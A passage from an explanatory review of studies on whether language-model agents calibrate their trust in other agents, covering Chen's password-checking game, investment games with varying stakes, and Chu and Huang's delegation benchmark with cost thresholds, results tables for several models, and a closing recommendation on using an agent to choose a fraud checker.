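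A high cosine similarity shows that stories about trust and stories about competence change the model's activity in similar ways. This may be partly because both sets of stories describe colleagues getting on well. A fifth of the pairs in a general list of emotions and attitudes also scored above 0.6. The measure can't show whether the model uses the direction when choosing which agents to rely on, or whether it would trust a competent agent more than an incompetent one. Researchers could test this by strengthening or weakening the direction inside a working agent and seeing whether it checks its partners less or more.

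### Checking less as a record grows

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust by how much an agent spends to avoid relying on others. Four agents have to assemble a password, and each knows one part of it. An agent can spend one of its four coins to check another's part. Submitting a wrong password kills the agent that submits it, but if nobody submits one, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three of the agents run on the model under test, and the fourth follows a script that determines when it makes mistakes.

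Chen compares each model with a version of itself that remembers nothing between games. The table shows the average number of checks per game.

| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
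| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

Opus and GPT-5.1 seem to trust by degrees. They checked least after a clean record, more after an early mistake, and most when they had no record. After one mistake, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much as it did with no record, and the mistake didn't change how much Sonnet checked. The counts include checks on all teammates, though, so some of the drop may reflect less caution toward teammates in general. After the mistake, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on the agent responsible, while Opus and Sonnet didn't.

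The models also responded to the pattern of failures. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the unreliable agent when that agent had made mistakes in the first two games, but only 24% when the mistakes were in games one and five. A forgetting factor would direct more checks at the agent in the second case, because its last mistake was more recent. Two failures in a row suggest a lasting fault, but the agent then answered correctly for nine games.

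Trusting too little reduced earnings. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking, seldom submitted a password, and earned 0.86 coins per game with a reliable partner, compared with 3.80 for GPT-5.1. Chen ran each condition only five or ten times, so small differences between models mean little. The puzzles were simple arithmetic, and the stakes were the same in every game.

### Adjusting reliance to the stakes

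Buyl and colleagues varied the stakes in their investment games. Without any trust-building, Gemini 2.0 invested 58% of a $10 budget, 42% of $1,000 and 33% of $100,000. GPT-4o's share fell from 79% at the smallest budget to 71% at the largest, while DeepSeek-V3 invested 75% at both. It's hard to say which model was right. Multiplying the gain and the loss by the same amount doesn't change the break-even threshold, but someone who can't afford to lose $100,000 should be more cautious, and a larger sum gives the partner more reason to keep it.

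Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, avoid this difficulty by stating all the probabilities and costs, so that they can calculate the best choice. Their test has 324 scenarios with three decisions each. In one of them, a model can delegate a job to a partner or pay for a guaranteed backup. If the backup costs F and a failed job costs L, delegating is worthwhile for that job when the partner's chance of success is above

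1 − F/L.

For the last job, a failure costs 12 and the backup costs 3.5, so the model should delegate only if the partner's chance of success is above 0.708. The partner may be good or bad at this kind of work, and a software update partway through may have changed that. If the partner succeeded at a similar job before the update, its chance of success is now 0.735 and the model should delegate. If it failed, the chance is 0.51 and the model should pay for the backup. A result from a different kind of job should make no difference. If a failure cost 14 instead of 12, the threshold would be 0.75, and the model should pay for the backup even if the partner had succeeded before.

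The table shows how often seven models made the best choice. The fourth column counts the checks they bought in 32 scenarios where no check was worth its price. The last column covers 15 scenarios where it was worth accepting a slightly worse first result to learn about a partner.

| Model | Best choice | All three choices best | Wasted checks (of 32) | Chose to learn (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
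| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 26 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 13 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 5 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 29 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 21 | 0 |

Most of the models were too willing to pay for checks. In one scenario, six of the seven paid 0.30 for a test that would reduce later losses by only 0.046 on average. More than half of the wasted checks couldn't have improved any later decision, whatever their result.

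Noticing evidence was easier than acting on it well. Chu and Huang also gave the models 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence or in how it arose. Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its choice in every pair, but in five pairs at least one of its choices wasn't the best. For example, after a partner passed a quality check, it paid for a stricter contract when the ordinary one would have been enough.

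Better estimates alone didn't fix this. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities that the evidence implied. Across 396 comparable decisions, this corrected 18 mistakes and introduced 10 new ones. Most of the decisions were already right, which left little room to improve, but some models clearly had trouble turning a correct probability into a choice.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score is strong evidence that a model can apply a threshold that depends on the stakes, since a model that ignored costs could hardly choose correctly 99% of the time. But no two paired histories differ only in the stakes, and each model went through each scenario once. The prompts also included every cost and probability, unlike a real supplier's email.

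The evidence is weakest for calibrated estimates, because none of these experiments asked a model how likely another agent was to succeed and compared its answers with that agent's actual success rate. The evidence for ranking agents is better, at least when the agents differ widely and the model knows the subject. The firm could therefore let its purchasing agent suggest which fraud checker to use, but have an ordinary program count that checker's successes and failures and compare the resulting estimate with the threshold.
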